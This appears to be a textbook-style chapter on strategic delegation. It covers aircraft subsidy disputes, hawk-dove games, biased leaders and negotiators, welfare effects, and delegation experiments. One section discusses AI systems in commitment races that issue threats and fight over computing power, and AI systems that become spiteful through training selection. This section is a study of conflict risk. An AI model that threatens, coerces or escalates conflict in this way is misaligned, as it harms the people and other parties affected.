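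The 1992 agreement did not last. The United States brought a WTO case over support for Airbus, and the EU responded with one over support for Boeing. The WTO found that both had broken the rules, as Harici's *EU member states vote to extend suspension of US retaliatory tariffs* recounts. According to Air Freight News, the WTO authorised US tariffs on $7.5 billion of EU goods in 2019 and EU tariffs on $4 billion of US goods a year later. The tariffs hit products such as cheese, wine and tobacco, whose makers had no part in the dispute.

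In June 2021 the two sides agreed to suspend these tariffs for five years. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2021) announced that they had also agreed on financing principles, including that any money for developing or producing large aircraft should be on market terms. Air Freight News reports that they hoped to reach a wider agreement on aircraft subsidies and to counter investment by "non-market actors", meaning China. Five years later they still had not reached that wider agreement.

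A third producer would reduce the value of an agreement between two governments not to subsidise. In the earlier market with three firms, two governments that kept to such an agreement while the third subsidised would earn 100 each, compared with 225 if nobody subsidised.

The five-year suspension of tariffs in the Airbus-Boeing dispute was due to end in July 2026, and a month beforehand the EU and the United States had still not agreed to extend it (Corlin, 2026, *Senior MEP fears Airbus-Boeing dispute could reignite EU-US tensions*). In early July the European Commission kept its own tariffs on hold, saying that the United States had not brought its tariffs back. The Commission can review the decision if trade relations change (MLex, 2026, *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute*). In a separate case about aircraft imports, the US government chose 180 days of negotiations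 over new tariffs (Corry, 2026, *US Government imposes 180 day pause on aircraft import tariffs*).

The truce was still in place at the end of October 2026, but a new loan to Airbus had strained it. In June the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, had agreed to lend Airbus a record €3 billion for research and development. Boeing asked the US government in July to press for details. In October the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that his office had received none and warned that the loan might violate the 2021 deal. The EU rejected the accusation and said it remained "fully committed" to the deal, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026).

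Whether the loan is a subsidy depends on its terms. If Airbus pays the market rate of interest, it gets nothing that it could not have got elsewhere. Each percentage point below that rate would be worth about €30 million a year. Even a cheap loan would influence Boeing only if it changed what Airbus did, for example by leading it to develop an aircraft that it would not otherwise have developed. A lump sum that Airbus received regardless of what it did would cost European taxpayers money without giving Boeing any reason to cut back.

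## Hawkish delegates in bargaining and conflict

An exporter can respond to a subsidised rival by cutting its output a little, but in a territorial dispute the only options may be to fight or give way. If both sides fight, they can destroy more than the territory is worth. A principal can gain by sending a hawkish agent, but only if the rival does not send one too.

### A prize that two sides might fight over

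Suppose two sides want a prize worth 4. Each can play hawk and fight for the prize, or play dove and give way if the other side fights. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and two doves share it, getting 2 each. If two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize, and the loser suffers damage worth 6. Each hawk's expected payoff is then half of 4 minus half of 6, which is −1.

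Each side's best response is to play dove against a hawk, for a payoff of 0, and hawk against a dove, for a payoff of 4. Direct play has a symmetric equilibrium in which each side plays hawk with probability 2/3. Hawk and dove then have the same expected payoff of 2/3, so neither side gains by changing, and the two sides fight 44% of the time.

Now suppose each principal can publicly send an agent who always fights. An ordinary agent, who shares their principal's objective, will give way to one who always fights.

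| | Principal 2 sends an ordinary agent | Principal 2 sends a hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 sends an ordinary agent | Each expects 2/3 | Principal 1 gets 0, principal 2 gets 4 |
| Principal 1 sends a hawk | Principal 1 gets 4, principal 2 gets 0 | Each expects −1 |

A principal does better with a hawk if the rival sends an ordinary agent (4 instead of 2/3), but with an ordinary agent if the rival sends a hawk (0 instead of −1). The principals are therefore playing a hawk-dove game of their own, also known as Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the same choice would be best whatever the rival did.

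In two of the equilibria, one principal sends a hawk and the other does not. There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each sends a hawk with probability q, where a hawk and an ordinary agent have the same expected payoff:

−q + 4(1 − q) = (2/3)(1 − q).

This gives q = 10/13, and each principal expects a payoff of 2/13, or about 0.15, compared with 0.67 under direct play. The chance of a fight rises from 44% to 62%. We can also read q as each side's uncertainty about what kind of agent the other will send, so the principals need not choose at random.

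In the earlier quantity market, by contrast, an owner whose rival offers a bonus still earns more by offering one too. Both owners would also lose by setting their bonuses in turn. The first would choose 20 and earn 300, and the second would choose 10 and earn 200, while each would earn 400 under direct play. In the hawk-dove game, a principal who publicly sends a hawk first gets the whole prize, because the other's best response is to give way. Principals therefore have a much stronger reason to move first in that game than owners do in the quantity market.

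### Tough negotiators

Negotiators can usually settle somewhere between winning everything and giving way, which makes the problem more like the quantity race. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, modelled two countries that each divide one unit of resources between something that benefits only themselves, such as health care, and something that benefits both, such as cutting carbon emissions. If the countries devote x₁ and x₂ to the shared good, the payoff to country 1's principal is

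x₁ + x₂ + θ ln(1 − x₁),

where θ measures how much the principal cares about the private good. Without an agreement, each country spends too little on the shared good because it ignores the benefit to the other.

Each principal can send an agent with a different θ to negotiate. The agents then reach the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get if the talks failed. The result depends on who chooses each country's spending if they fail. In Segendorff's example, both principals have a θ of 0.2.

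| | Agents' θ | Share spent on the shared good | Payoff of each principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiations | – | 80% | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate in person | 0.20 | 90% | 1.340 |
| Agents negotiate, but principals decide if talks fail | 0.28 | 86% | 1.327 |
| Agents negotiate and also decide if talks fail | 0.50 | 75% | 1.223 |

An agent who cares little about emissions would do little to cut them if the talks failed. When the agent controls that decision, the other side has more to lose from failure and accepts worse terms. If one principal sends an agent with a θ of 0.5 and the other negotiates in person, the first gets a payoff of about 1.38 and the second about 1.10. With only these two options, each principal does better by sending the tougher agent, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had never negotiated.

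This is a prisoner's dilemma because the agents always reach an agreement. Two tough agents produce a worse deal but don't fight, so a principal has no reason to send a softer agent when the rival sends a tough one.

The principals could limit the damage by keeping the power to decide what happens if talks fail. However, when Segendorff let the principals choose how much authority to delegate, they gave their agents full authority.

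### Leaders who are biased towards war

Citizens may prefer a leader who is keener on war than they are, because other countries will pay to avoid a fight. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) measure a leader's bias by dividing the leader's share of the gains from war by their share of the risks. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the whole country would, while one with a bias of 2 gives the gains twice as much weight.

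In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the winner also takes 40 from the loser, so each country expects to lose 10 overall. But a leader with a bias of B values the expected gain at 20B and the expected loss at 30, and so wants war if B is above 1.5.

The other country can offer a payment to prevent the war. The leader also values this payment at B times its size, so the smallest payment the leader will accept is 20 − 30/B. A bias of 2 brings in 5, and a bias of 3 brings in 10, which is the most an unbiased leader of the other country would pay. With any higher bias, the countries go to war.

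If both leaders have a bias of 2, both want war, so neither will pay the other to keep the peace and each country expects to lose 10. If only one leader has this bias, that leader's country gains 5 and the other loses 5. Choosing a leader is another hawk-dove game because each country would like to be the only one with a biased leader, but would rather pay 5 than fight a war in which it expects to lose 10.

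Jackson and Morelli found that if each country has some chance of winning a war, there is always an equilibrium in which no war occurs and at least one country has a leader biased towards war. There can also be equilibria with war, in which each country picks an extremely biased leader because it expects the other to do the same, but Jackson and Morelli consider these less plausible. These results assume that a country can commit to peace in return for a payment. If payments are impossible, citizens prefer an unbiased leader, because a biased one would only start wars they do not want.

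War becomes more likely when countries have to choose their leaders before they know what a war would be worth. Suppose the winner would take either 40 or 60. If it is 60, a leader with a bias of 3 would demand more than the other country would give up, which would cause a war. A leader with a bias of 2 would avoid war in both cases, getting 5 if the winner would take 40 and 10 if the winner would take 60. The country does better on average with the bias of 3 if it is more than 80% sure that the winner would take only 40. At 90%, for example, it gets an average of 8 instead of 5.5, but has a 10% chance of war.

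Krainin and Slinkman (2017) extended the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. They found that a country able to choose its leader always picks one biased towards war, and that war sometimes breaks out only after a long delay.

Jackson and Morelli suggest their model may help explain why democracies rarely fight each other, since two unbiased leaders can always agree on a payment if treaties are enforceable. This explanation requires democratic leaders to be less biased than others, which Jackson and Morelli assume but do not test.

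### When a softer agent works better

In the hawk-dove game with a prize of 4, an agent who always gives way is no use, because an ordinary rival will take the prize. But a softer agent can help when the rival tends to match its opponent's behavior.

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) studies both possibilities. In its model, two doves get 0 each. A hawk always loses c but gains m if the other side is a dove, while a dove who meets a hawk loses d. Switching from dove to hawk is therefore worth d − c against a hawk and m − c against a dove.

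Let c be 3. If d is 2 and m is 4, the best response to a hawk is to retreat, as in Chicken. If d is 4 and m is 2, the best response is to match the other side. A hawkish agent then gets −3, because the rival also becomes a hawk, while a visibly peaceful agent gets 0, the best result available.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, neither side knows the other's cost of acting as a hawk, so even moderates may become hawks out of fear. Sending a peaceful agent could calm a moderate rival, but the side that sends one loses 4 if the rival would fight anyway. If both sides would otherwise become hawks and lose 3 each, sending a peaceful agent is worthwhile as long as the chance that the rival would fight anyway is below 75%.

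It can be hard to tell which case applies in a real conflict. Baliga and Sjöström cite research on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict that found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. If so, the two sides may respond differently to toughness.

Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that toughness provokes toughness when conflict is cheap and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise it makes the rival retreat. But a softer agent does not always help even in the first case. Suppose each side controls half of a territory, values its own half at 5 and the other half at 1, and would win a fight 80% of the time if it moved first. Considering only the effect on the rival, the model gives the following results:

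| Cost of a fight to each side | Better agent | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | Slightly tougher | It concedes less if challenged, so the rival has less to gain from a challenge |
| Between 1.2 and 2 | Slightly softer | The rival responds by becoming softer too |
| Above 2 | Slightly tougher | The rival retreats |

Principals may also prefer a softer agent when more than two parties are negotiating. Harstad (2010) found in *Strategic delegation and voting rules* that a representative who is reluctant to change the status quo may bargain better, but an enthusiastic one is more likely to be included in the winning majority. Voters have more reason to send a reluctant representative when a decision requires a larger majority.

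### Commitment races

Because a principal in the hawk-dove game gains by committing first, both may rush to commit before they understand the consequences. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could face this danger. A system that cares only about the consequences of its actions will give in to a credible threat if resisting would leave it worse off. It will also threaten others when it expects them to give in. Such systems would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit before it learns what the others have done.

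In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems, A and B, each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they have different ideas of what is fair. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of computing power, and B can use at most 50. One standard, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains and gives each of them 50. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets 67 and B gets 33. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 117 units and they end up fighting, though each believes it is only punishing an unfair demand.

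The payoffs in Chicken imply that a visible commitment can force the other side to give way, and that two incompatible commitments hurt both sides. The claim that advanced AI systems would care only about consequences in this way and rush to bind themselves permanently is conjecture. Kokotajlo expected AI systems to be more prone to this than people, partly because they could bind themselves by changing their own code and might care less about their reputations. He described his claims as "weakly held" and was not certain that the problem was big.

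Some critics see no need to hurry. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a system (ASI means artificial superintelligence) can keep thinking until it reads the other side's commitment, and that this deadline is not urgent. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that a system might even refuse to look until it is ready, because a commitment cannot influence a rival that does not know about it. But the other side could also refuse to look, and then both might commit to incompatible demands.

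Another response is to reject unfair demands some of the time. Suppose system B thinks that A deserves 50 units, but A demands 67. If B accepts with a probability just below 75%, A gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it would do better asking for 50. A disagreement about fairness then prevents a deal about a quarter of the time rather than every time. This discourages A from making the demand only if A knows B's policy before it commits.

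Commitments can also depend on what the other side has committed to. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives the example of a system that demands everything if it can prove that its rival would accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. Two systems with this policy could settle on half each, but either would fight a system that had committed to taking 70%. The model assumes only two systems, fully credible commitments and no private information.

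### When advanced AI systems might fight

AI systems could also come into conflict for other reasons. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, examined how to reduce conflict between AGIs, meaning AI systems with general abilities. Building on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war, Clifton and colleagues identify three main reasons why rational systems might end up in a fight that leaves them all worse off:

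- **Private information.** One side may demand too much because it does not know how willing the other is to fight, and the other may have reasons not to reveal this.
- **Inability to commit to peace.** A country may attack a growing rival now if the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its power later.
- **Incompatible commitments.** Each side may commit to a demand without knowing what the other has committed to.

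The hawk-dove delegation game shows how the third problem can arise. A principal does best by sending a hawk if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is below 10/13, or about 77%. If two principals each put that chance at 50%, both will send hawks, and each can expect a payoff of −1.

Advanced AI systems might be better than people at solving the first two problems. For example, they could let each other inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a new system to carry out a treaty. Clifton and colleagues give several reasons why this might fail. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can build such safeguards, and a system that spends time making itself more transparent could fall behind its rivals. Some systems may also be too complex for anyone to verify how willing they are to fight.

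Being better at making commitments does not solve the third problem and could make it worse. Clifton and colleagues suggest that systems could agree in advance to bargain again if their first demands clash. They also mention safe Pareto improvements, which can make failed bargaining less harmful to both sides.

An AI system might also become hawkish without anyone intending it. If developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents, a system can improve its chances of being selected by harming an opponent, even if this also leaves it somewhat worse off. Such selection would have a similar effect to paying a manager to reduce a rival's profit. Evolutionary game theorists have studied how spite can spread in this way, but Clifton and colleagues present its emergence in AI training only as a possibility. Experiments in which people tell language models to bargain hard do not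 test this possibility, because the aggression comes from the instructions.

Spite makes peaceful settlements harder to reach. In Jackson and Morelli's example, an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid a war that costs each country 10. A leader who counted half of the other country's losses as gains and half of its gains as losses would pay at most 3.3.

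## What the race does to customers and bystanders

A race that is bad for the principals can still be good for society. When two firms overproduce, much of their loss goes to customers as lower prices, whereas two sides that fight destroy part of what they are fighting over. Whether society gains depends on what happens to customers, taxpayers and people outside the market.

### What customers gain when firms overproduce

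Consumer surplus is the most that customers would have paid for what they buy, minus what they pay. In the quantity market, where the price is 60 minus total output and production costs nothing, the firms sell 40 units at a price of 20 under direct play. Buyers would have paid between 20 and almost 60 per unit, so they gain 20 per unit on average, and consumer surplus is 800. Adding the firms' profits, which are also 800, gives a total surplus of 1,600.

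| | Price | Combined profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement to restrict output | 30 | 900 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Direct play | 20 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Both owners reward relative profit | 15 | 675 | 1,012.5 | 1,687.5 |
| Both owners reward sales | 12 | 576 | 1,152 | 1,728 |
| Price equal to cost | 0 | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

When both owners use sales bonuses, they lose 224 between them and customers gain 352. Most of the customers' gain comes from the owners, because the price falls by 8 on the 40 units that the firms would have sold anyway, which transfers 320. The 8 extra units cost nothing to make and are worth 16 each to their buyers on average, so they add 128 of new value. Customers get 32 of this and the owners get 96.

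If the owners agreed to stop using bonuses, customers would lose more than the owners gained. Customers would also lose if the owners switched to relative-profit contracts, which keep prices higher and so reduce profits less.

The gain to customers may not last if the race drives a firm out of business. Suppose each firm must also pay 300 a year to stay open. Under direct play each has 100 left, but with the bonuses each loses 12 a year, so one may close. If the other then sells 30 units at a price of 30, consumer surplus falls to 450, below the 800 under direct play.

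### When customers lose too

Customers gain if delegation lowers prices and lose if it raises them. Owners gain if their actions are strategic complements and lose if they are strategic substitutes. These effects can occur in any combination, including one in which everyone loses.

Consider two goods that people use together, such as a ferry to an island and a room in the island's only hotel. If the hotel charges more, fewer people take the ferry. Suppose each firm sells

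q₁ = 1 − p₁ − 0.5p₂

and production costs nothing. Under direct play each firm charges 0.40 and earns 0.160. If one firm raises its price, the other's best response is to lower its own by a quarter as much. Each owner therefore wants a manager who charges more than the owner would, because this makes the other firm charge less.

Formulas from Miller and Pazgal imply that each owner tells the manager to maximise the firm's own profit minus a fifth of the other firm's. An owner who does this alone raises the firm's profit slightly, from 0.160 to 0.161. When both do it, each firm earns only 0.156, and customers also lose because the price of each good rises to 0.417. Prices were already too high under direct play, since each firm ignored how its price reduced the other's sales. A single owner of both firms would charge 0.333 for each good, earn more in total and leave customers better off.

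The next table compares this market with the earlier one for substitute goods, in which each firm sells 1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂. Each entry shows the change from direct play to delegation with relative-profit contracts.

| Goods and what the firms set | Price | Combined profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, quantities | 0.800 → 0.750 | 0.960 → 0.938 | 0.720 → 0.781 | 1.680 → 1.719 |
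| Substitutes, prices | 0.667 → 0.750 | 0.889 → 0.938 | 0.889 → 0.781 | 1.778 → 1.719 |
| Complementary goods, prices | 0.400 → 0.417 | 0.320 → 0.312 | 0.107 → 0.094 | 0.427 → 0.406 |
| Complementary goods, quantities | 0.444 → 0.417 | 0.296 → 0.312 | 0.074 → 0.094 | 0.370 → 0.406 |

When firms set the prices of substitute goods, customers lose more than twice what the owners gain from using softer managers. Delegation leads to the same price whether firms set prices or quantities, but banning these contracts would help customers where firms set prices and hurt them where firms set quantities. A regulator would therefore need to know how the firms compete.

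Everyone can also gain when network effects are strong enough for the owners to profit from sales bonuses. *Network Externalities and Strategic Managerial Delegation in Cournot Duopoly* shows that delegation under quantity competition raises consumer surplus and social welfare regardless of how strong the network effect is. In the earlier network example with n = 0.9, sales bonuses raise consumer surplus from 5,000 to about 85,000.

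### Who pays for export subsidies

In a subsidy race, taxpayers at home pay for lower prices for customers abroad. If both governments in the quantity market pay the equilibrium subsidy of 12 per unit, the effects compared with no subsidies are as follows.

| Group | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Taxpayers in the two exporting countries | −576 |
| The two exporting firms | +352 |
| Foreign buyers | +352 |
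| World as a whole | +128 |

If each $1 of subsidy costs the economy $1.20, as in an earlier example, the world gains only about 14.

A subsidy race hurts exporters in countries that do not subsidise. If a third country's firm sells in the same market without a subsidy, its profit falls from 225 to 56 when the other two governments choose their best subsidies. A country whose government cannot afford to subsidise can therefore lose heavily when others do.

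When exporters compete on price, by contrast, the export taxes that Eaton and Grossman recommend hurt buyers. In the earlier price-setting market, when both governments tax exports, the two countries' combined income rises by 0.037 but foreign buyers lose 0.079.

### When production causes pollution

Consumer surplus leaves out people who neither buy nor sell the product. In the quantity market, the race adds 8 units of output, each worth 16 to its buyer on average. If each unit pollutes, society gains from the race when the harm is less than 16 per unit and loses when it is more, even though customers pay less.

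*“Green” managerial delegation theory* (Buccella, Fanti and Gori, 2020) describes a model by Bárcena-Ruiz and Garzón in which the government taxes firms' emissions. Sales bonuses lower profits and increase environmental damage, but social welfare rises because the benefits of extra output outweigh the damage. Pal found in 2012 that these effects reverse under price competition, where delegation raises profits and reduces environmental damage but lowers welfare.

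Owners could also tie managers' pay to emissions. Buccella and colleagues found that two owners who compete on quantity would both earn more with such contracts than with sales bonuses, but each still chooses the sales bonus.

Softer competition can help bystanders by reducing pollution. Disney, Microsoft and Shell have charged their own divisions for carbon emissions, and *Self-Imposed Carbon Taxes* (Marshall and Parra, 2026) shows how this could be profitable. In its model, two firms sell competing products, but only firm 1 pollutes. With one set of numbers, each firm sets a price of 1 and gets half the customers. If firm 1's headquarters taxes its sales division 0.75 per unit for emissions, the division raises its price to 1.50 and the rival raises its own to 1.25. Firm 1's market share falls to 37.5%, but its profit rises from 0.50 to 0.56 because the tax stays within the company.

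Customers pay more, but firm 1's emissions fall by a quarter. Without a carbon tax, society gains if the pollution from each unit causes more than 0.125 of harm. This threshold is low partly because every customer in the model still buys one unit. Higher prices only move money from customers to firms, apart from the loss to customers who switch to a product they like less.

### Climate negotiators who care less about the climate

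In Segendorff's example, two countries lose by sending negotiators who care less about emissions than their principals do. Voters can lose in the same way by electing politicians who care less about the environment than they do. In *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005) found that in the extreme case of purely global pollution, the elected politicians ignore the environment and their agreement achieves nothing. Voters can be better off, and the environment cleaner, if governments cannot negotiate. The extra pollution also harms people in other countries and future generations, who have no vote in these elections.

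Rules for trading emissions can create a similar incentive. Many governments issue a limited number of emission permits, which firms can buy and sell. If two countries link their markets, firms can use permits from either one. In *Strategic Delegation and International Permit Markets*, Habla and Winkler (2017) modelled two countries that each choose an official to decide how many permits to issue. They assumed that each extra tonne of emissions does the same damage.

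When the permit markets are separate, the number of permits one country issues does not affect the other's best choice, so neither principal gains by distorting its official's goals. When the markets are linked, extra permits from one country lower the price, so the other issues fewer. Each principal then appoints an official who cares less about climate damage than the principal does. Habla and Winkler illustrated this with numbers loosely based on China and the European Union.

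| | China's payoff | EU's payoff | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate markets | 4.42 | 2.70 | 3.81 |
| Linked markets, undistorted officials | 4.48 | 2.73 | 3.63 |
| Linked markets, distorted officials | 4.49 | 2.67 | 3.75 |

In this example, China's official treats climate damage as a benefit. China gains slightly from the distortions while the EU loses, so this is not strictly a delegation race. The EU would rather keep its market separate than link it to China's and accept the distortions. Other countries would still prefer the link, because emissions would be 3.75 instead of 3.81, but the EU has no reason to count that benefit.

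In an earlier version of the paper, Habla and Winkler (2016) assumed that each tonne of emissions does more damage than the last. Principals then have a reason to choose officials who are less green even when the markets are separate, and linking the markets strengthens that reason.

Different treaty rules can reverse the distortion. *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements* (Spycher and Winkler, 2020) studies treaties that make each member count only part of the damage its emissions do to members. The treaty measures this damage by how much the members' agents care about it, so a principal who appoints a greener agent makes the other members cut their emissions more. If the treaty counts only half the damage, agents who care twice as much about it as their principals do will choose the emissions the principals want.

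When principals choose their agents before the agents decide whether to join a treaty, a modest enough treaty can attract every country and still achieve the principals' best outcome. This depends on members following the treaty's rules, and Spycher and Winkler propose a permit market with refunds that would give each country an incentive to follow them.

### Bystanders of wars and resource races

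In the earlier hawk-dove game, a fight destroys 6 of value and no customer benefits. When both principals can send hawks, the chance of a fight rises from 44% to 62%, and their combined average loss rises by about 1.03. If neighbouring countries also lose 6 from a fight, for example through lost trade and the arrival of refugees, their average loss rises by the same amount.

Neighbours who care only about avoiding a fight would be happiest if exactly one side sent a hawk and the other side knew about it in time, because it would then give way.

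Races for natural resources can benefit customers today while harming people later. Suppose the two firms in the quantity market catch fish and pay their captains a bonus per tonne. The bonuses raise the total catch from 40 tonnes to 48, which makes fish cheaper. But if each extra tonne leaves fewer fish to breed and costs future fishers and their customers more than 16, the loss outweighs today's gain.

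Some commitments also outlast the people who make them. Habla and Winkler note that a country could commit itself to high emissions by building long-lived, polluting energy infrastructure instead of appointing a less green official, and that this would cause a similar race to the bottom. A new government would find this infrastructure harder to replace than an official.

### When outsiders should want the race stopped

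Whether outsiders should want the race stopped depends on more than the principals' losses. In a market, it also depends on whether the race lowers prices, whether the firms can survive it, and how much each extra unit harms people who do not buy it. Extra output is good for society if that harm is smaller than the unit's value to its buyer minus the cost of making it. For subsidies, the full cost of raising the taxes that fund them also counts. For conflicts, the most important question is whether hawkish agents make fights more or less likely.

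| Case | Principals | Customers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms set quantities of substitute goods | Lose | Gain | Lose if production pollutes |
| Firms set prices of substitute goods | Gain | Lose | Gain if production pollutes |
| Firms set prices of complementary goods | Lose | Lose | Gain if production pollutes |
| Firms set quantities of complementary goods | Gain | Gain | Lose if production pollutes |
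| Governments subsidise exporters that set quantities | Lose | Foreign buyers gain | Unsubsidised exporters lose |
| Voters elect less green negotiators | Can all lose | – | Other countries and future generations lose |
| Both sides in a conflict can send hawks | Lose | – | Neighbours lose if fights spread harm |

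## Whether people and firms race in practice

In a laboratory experiment on the quantity market by Huck and colleagues, most owners refused to offer the sales bonus, although in theory every owner should. Refusing made sense because rival managers did not cut their output as predicted. Later experiments and data on executive pay fit the theory better, but even there the rival's reaction is often weak or hard to measure.

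### Why most owners refused the bonus

Huck and colleagues recruited 72 students in Berlin to play owners and managers. Each owner kept the same manager for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, the owners of two competing firms each chose whether to pay their manager for profit alone or add the equilibrium bonus of 12 per unit. Everyone saw both contracts, and each manager then chose one of four possible outputs.

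The bonus contract paid managers no more on average than the other contract, and managers' pay did not come out of owners' profits, so an owner could not save money by refusing the bonus.

The experiment had three versions, with 24 students in each. In the first, the same two firms competed for all 15 years, and the managers chose an output four times a year, which gave them time to learn. The second was the same except that each firm faced a randomly drawn rival every year. In the third, the rival also changed every year, but the managers chose only once a year. This version is closest to the one-off game in the theory.

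| | Predicted | Same rival, four choices a year | Changing rival, four choices | Changing rival, one choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners choosing the bonus | 100% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 26.7% |
| Output of each firm when neither has the bonus | 20 | 18.7 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| Output of a firm with the bonus when its rival has none | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| Output of that rival | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |
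| Output of each firm when both have the bonus | 24 | 24.6 | 24.1 | 25.4 |

Owners chose the bonus in only 109 of 540 cases. When managers chose four times a year, experience did not bring owners closer to the prediction, and every owner with changing rivals paid for profit alone in the last five years. In the single-choice version, use of the bonus rose from 14 of 60 choices in the first five years to 20 of 60 in the last five, but the trend was not statistically significant.

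An owner who offers the bonus is counting on the other firm to cut output from 20 units to 16. In the single-choice version, firms without the bonus produced only half a unit less when their rival had it. In the other two versions, they produced 3 or 4 units more. One reason is that managers who met repeatedly had been holding output slightly below 20 to keep the price up, and they stopped when one of them had a bonus.

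This made the bonus unprofitable. The average outputs in the single-choice version imply that an owner whose rival paid for profit alone earned about 376 by doing the same and about 345 by adding the bonus. If the rival offered the bonus, the figures were about 270 without it and 236 with it. Huck and colleagues used the owners' actual earnings and found that paying for profit alone was the better choice in all three versions, whatever the other owner did. Both owners offered the bonus in only 13 of 270 cases, though, so there is little evidence on what happens when they do.

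The managers with the bonus behaved roughly as their contracts predict. If the rival makes 20.6 units, a manager with the bonus earns the most by making 25.7, and these managers made 26.3 on average. The managers without the bonus departed from the theory. Against a rival making 26.3 units, they would have earned the most by making about 17, but they made 20.6. The extra output cost their own firm only about 5% of its profit, because profit changes little near its highest point, but it cost the rival's owner, who had offered the bonus, about 22%.

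Huck and colleagues suggest that these managers disliked earning less than someone in the same position. Ordinary cooperation between owners could also explain some of the results, but probably not all. Huck and colleagues cite earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments in which about 22% of choices were cooperative when partners changed and 52% when they stayed the same, and cooperation declined over time. In every version of the delegation experiment, at least 73% of owners' choices were for profit alone, and this share did not decline significantly.

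The two firms in the experiment were identical, so a manager whose rival had a bonus could easily see the difference in earnings as unfair. Huck and colleagues thought the theory might predict behavior better if one firm had lower costs, since the players would then have to accept some inequality.

### When owners have more contracts to choose from

Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzís and colleagues (2016), in *Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies*, gave owners a wider choice. Owners could combine the firm's own profit with either its revenue or its performance relative to the rival, and could choose the weights. The 2012 version, *Managerial compensation contracts in quantity-setting duopoly*, reports that owners chose relative performance more often, as the theory predicts, and that output responded to the contract terms as expected.

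An earlier account, *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* (2008), also found that owners preferred relative-performance contracts, but reported that output did not respond to the type of contract or its terms. If so, the contracts could not have worked as commitments, because a rival has no reason to react to a contract that does not change what the manager does. The 2008 account suggests instead that owners chose relative-performance contracts because they allow outcomes that are better for both owners. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which contracts owners choose than about whether those contracts influence rivals.

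Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, tested both directions of distortion with 180 participants in the Netherlands. Each principal chose a weight w between 0 and 2, and the agent's earnings were

w × own principal's payoff + (1 − w) × other principal's payoff.

A weight of 1 means no distortion. An agent with a higher weight gains from hurting the other principal, and an agent with a lower weight gains from helping. An agent with a weight of 1.4 loses 0.4 units for each unit the other principal earns.

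Half the sessions used a game with strategic substitutes and half used one with strategic complements. Potters and Yang described both games in neutral terms, without mentioning firms or prices. Each principal kept the same agent and weight for three rounds and then got a new agent. In each round, all four players saw both weights before the agents acted.

| | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
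|---|---|---|
| Predicted weight | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Average weight chosen | 1.382 | 1.186 |
| Share of weights above 1 | 74% | 60% |
| Predicted payoff of each principal without distortion | 73.5 | 44.4 |
| Predicted payoff of each principal with distortion | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Average payoff of principals in the experiment | 64.5 | 44.6 |

With strategic substitutes, principals distorted their agents' goals almost exactly as much as predicted, and earned 12% less than they would in theory have earned with undistorted agents. This experiment resembles a delegation race more closely than the others described here.

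But the rivals' reactions were much weaker than the theory requires. Potters and Yang estimated how each agent's action depended on both principals' weights. Their estimates imply that when a higher weight led one agent to do one unit more, the rival agent did only about 0.08 units less. If agents had cared only about their own earnings, the reduction would have been about 0.29 units at the average weight. Potters and Yang calculated that the equilibrium weight would be about 1.16 with agents who behaved like those in the experiment. The principals therefore chose more aggressive agents than was in their own interest.

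In theory, principals should choose cooperative agents under strategic complements, but most chose competitive ones, and their choices did not move towards the predicted weight over time. Potters and Yang point out that the agents were already more cooperative than their contracts gave them reason to be. A principal then has little to gain from making an agent even more cooperative, and may do better by bringing the agent's goals closer to the principal's own interests. Given how the agents behaved, the equilibrium weight would be about 1.10, much closer to the observed 1.186 than to the predicted 0.6.

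Some principals may also have wanted to beat the other side for its own sake. The average weight was above 1 in both games, and the most common choice with strategic substitutes was 2, the most competitive weight available. A desire to win would raise the weights in both games, so comparing the games tests strategic thinking better than either average alone. Principals chose significantly higher weights with substitutes than with complements, but the gap was only about 0.2, while the theory predicted 0.8.

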